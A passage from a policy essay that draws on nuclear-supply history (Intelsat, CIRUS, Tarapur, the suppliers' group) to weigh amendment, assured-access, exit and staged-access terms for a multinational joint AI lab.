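The founders also need a fixed procedure for amending their agreement. The suppliers' group needed unanimity and went years without a full meeting. Intelsat did better, with interim agreements that obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent ones. The talks opened in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote, originally 60.1 per cent, at 40 per cent. Intelsat also had a rule for breaking deadlocks. Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members, but on budgets, contracts and some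 other matters the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent if the members hadn't agreed within sixty days.

Forethought's draft promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If the pace held, there would be nearly seventeen of METR's doublings in five years, and nobody can plan for that. A review every six months would suit the technology better. MAGIC suggested a limit of 10^24 operations in 2023, and Forethought chose one a thousand times higher in 2026, so a number written into a founding treaty can soon be out of date. Forethought acknowledges that Intelsat's bargain may be harder to repeat. The Americans gave up long-term influence partly because they expected their lead in satellites to shrink, whereas their lead in AI might grow.

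### Assured access and exit

Members need to know that they will keep their access if they follow the rules. Nuclear buyers had reason to doubt this after Tarapur and Canada's changes to its terms. Abecassis and colleagues build their case around the same fear, that a foreign provider could restrict, degrade or end its service. They published it seven months before the June 2026 order.

An assured-access clause could promise that only the lab's own procedure may suspend a member, and that no host government will use its export law to do so. That promise is weak if all the machines are in one country, so the lab could keep working copies of each model in at least two member countries. A single government then couldn't cut off the other members, but thieves or a dishonest host would have another copy to steal.

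The clauses on penalties and assured access conflict, because any leverage strong enough to punish a partner that cheats can also coerce an honest one. The founders can't remove this conflict, but they can decide who may use the leverage and on what evidence. At Tarapur, an outside supplier controlled the fuel, and its legislature could change the conditions on its own.

An exit clause for a joint AI lab should say what happens to goods already delivered, which the Tarapur agreement left open. A departing member would give several months' notice and receive no new weights during that time, so that it couldn't collect the latest version before leaving. Its promises about forbidden uses and derived models, and the inspections that check them, would continue for as long as it held anything from the lab. The American law of 1978 required safeguards in new agreements to last in the same way. The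 clause should also say what happens to the member's money, the data and chips it contributed, and its nationals on the staff.

These duties would be hard to enforce if a member left on hostile terms, as Canada and the United States found with the CIRUS plutonium, but the remaining members would at least have a written basis for acting together. MAGIC's members would stop selling advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to a signatory that broke its obligations. A similar rule could cover former members.

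### The case against strict terms at the start

Strict founding terms might prevent a joint AI lab from forming. Canadian officials thought that India would buy elsewhere or finish CIRUS alone if pressed, and the Americans dropped their demand for full-scope safeguards in 1975 to keep France in the talks. Governments considering a joint AI lab can instead buy hosted access from American companies or download open models, including Chinese ones that American start-ups already use.

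If Canada had insisted on inspection in 1956 and India had refused, India would probably have needed more time to make its plutonium, because it relied heavily on foreign designs and training. The case for accepting weaker terms was stronger with France. Without France, the London group would have lost its influence over one of the main sellers of reprocessing plants, and France later gave up its sales to South Korea and Pakistan partly under pressure from other members. It may be right to accept weaker terms from a state that could become a rival supplier, but there is little reason to do so for a state that mainly wants to receive technology.

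The second objection is that nobody can list uses they haven't foreseen. American officials foresaw a "peaceful" explosion years before India's test, but the drafters of the trigger list missed the inverters that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges. AI will probably produce more surprises. Hausenloy and colleagues note that today's models often show abilities nobody expected, some of which emerge only after millions of people have used the models. A list of forbidden uses will always be incomplete, and the lab would depend on its panel and its six-monthly reviews to catch what the list left out.

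Staged access answers part of both objections, because a state can join on light terms and accept heavier ones only when it wants more. Several proposals already sort countries into tiers. Forethought's Intelsat report suggests full technical access for a few founders and less for later members, the European blueprint has its tiers, and MAGIC would keep its most advanced research to a few. Those tiers depend mainly on who a country is. The nuclear record suggests making them depend on what it has done, since suppliers won the most from buyers who were still waiting for the next delivery. For example:

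| Stage | What the member receives | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosted access | Accept the list of forbidden uses and declare its chips |
| 2 | The right to adapt models on the lab's computers | Let inspectors confirm the declaration |
| 3 | Encrypted weights on its own computers | Pass a year of inspections and accept the terms on derived models |

A patient government could behave well until the last stage and then break its word, as British analysts feared Pakistan might with its French reprocessing plant. So the lab should never leave for the last stage anything it couldn't tolerate losing. If a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, even the most trusted members might have to use it through hosted access.

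Founders who have paid for the lab may object to waiting. Later members may object too, because they would see the same distinction between haves and have-nots that Indira Gandhi complained of in 1968. Putting every founder, including the largest, through the same stages would address some of these objections.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If 6 kilograms of plutonium go missing from a store, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains and checking it against the records. This method would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place. AI inspectors would have to monitor who has access to the weights and how much data leaves the building, which is closer to guarding secrets than to accounting for material. In this respect, the closest nuclear case is the theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs.

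Plutonium that the CIRUS reactor made in the 1970s could still go into a weapon today, so India lost little of its arsenal when its suppliers cut it off. A copied AI model, however, loses its commercial edge within months if others keep improving theirs. A joint AI lab may therefore have more leverage over former members than Canada had over India, provided the lab stays near the frontier.

Uranium and reactors came from a few suppliers, and governments controlled most of their exports. Private companies lead in AI, and Forethought's Intelsat report points out that governments have been far less involved in it than they were in satellites. A member suspended from a joint lab may become a company's customer instead. Companies would therefore need rules that match the lab's, just as Canada needed other suppliers to adopt its condition, unless the members also banned rival training, as MAGIC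 and Forethought propose.

A bomb is also a single, recognisable product, and a country can live comfortably without one. AI may run through most of an economy, as Abecassis and colleagues expect, and being cut off from it could hurt a country far more than losing a reactor contract. That makes the threat of suspension more powerful, but it also makes states more determined never to depend on AI that others can cut off. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a group of governments with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology altogether, which they see as an advantage because it protects members from a monopoly. Members of the suppliers' group likewise often could not agree to refuse a sale.

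Nuclear trade mostly ran from seller to buyer, but members of a joint lab would each contribute something, whether chips, researchers, data or money. If the lab suspended the country that housed a quarter of its computers, it could lose those computers. The founders could limit this risk by making sure that no member provided anything the others couldn't replace. That would be very hard in a lab that included the United States, which had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.
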